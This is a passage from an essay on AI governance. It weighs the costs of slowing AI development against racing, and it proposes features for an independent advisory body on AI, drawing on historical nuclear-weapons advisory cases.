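Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously think restraint would be worse. If an authoritarian government built the most powerful AI first, as Amodei fears, it might gain lasting power over its own people and everyone else, and that could be as hard to reverse as an accident. Barnett and Scher accept that a halt would be hard to arrange, would slow AI's benefits and might have to last decades. They also see a moderate risk that a halt would leave the world stuck with bad political arrangements.

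Delaying AI could do real harm by delaying its benefits. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths, equal to 0.075 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

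That is a low bar for someone who thinks the risk is several per cent and that safety researchers would use the year well. Someone who thinks the time would be wasted, or that a more reckless developer would take the lead, should oppose the delay however large the danger. So the two sides disagree about what a delay would achieve as well as about the danger.

Racing also carries security risks, so a government can't assume that a bigger lead in AI will always make it safer. Patell and Guest warn that if other governments came to fear that American AI threatened their survival, they might attack to stop it, even at the risk of nuclear war. They don't claim that this is likely, and they note that AI may never give any country enough of an advantage to threaten others' survival.

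Commercial incentives also work against a slowdown, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* suggests they could make one unlikely. These incentives are a reason to expect restraint to fail if companies have to arrange it themselves, but they don't show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

### Designing better advice

A committee cannot ensure that a leader follows its advice, but a well-designed one can make it harder for the leader to reject that advice without considering it. The older cases suggest what such a committee would need.

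- **A mandate to recommend.** The body should have explicit permission to advise against building something. The UN's scientific panel on AI lacks this.
- **Access to evidence.** Kennan advised on the Super without knowing how many atomic bombs the country had. Much of the evidence on AI belongs to private companies, so the body would need a legal right to see their test results and records of internal use.
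- **Independence from the companies.** Many of the people who know the most work for the firms or depend on them for access. Members should have no financial stake in the outcome, and access should not depend on a company's goodwill.
- **Publication.** The White House released Garwin's report on the supersonic airliner only after Congress had ended the project. For sensitive tests of verification methods, Daley suggests keeping the methods secret but publishing the conclusions and how uncertain they are.
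- **A fallback.** The body should work out what the government ought to do if it rejects the main advice. This has a cost, because a leader may find it easier to reject a recommendation that comes with a milder alternative.
- **Protection for dissenters.** Fixed terms and a right to publish a minority opinion would help members who disagree. Seaborg's letter about the Super never reached the GAC's report, and Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb became part of the case against him. Company employees who give evidence would need legal protection too.

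Choosing the members is difficult because AI experts differ in how much they know about catastrophic risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about such risk. Their familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how they saw the danger. A president could therefore influence the advice by appointing either general AI researchers or safety specialists. A body that included both would probably agree less often, but its agreement would be stronger evidence that the advice was sound.

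*Safety Features* recommends modelling oversight of a government AI project on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The board can't give orders, but the law requires the Secretary of Energy to accept or reject its recommendations publicly. Such a requirement would have helped in several of the older cases, where officials ignored advice or kept it secret. But the board advises on how to run the weapons facilities safely, not on whether the country should build the weapons. An AI board modelled on it would need a broader mandate before it could recommend forgoing a capability.
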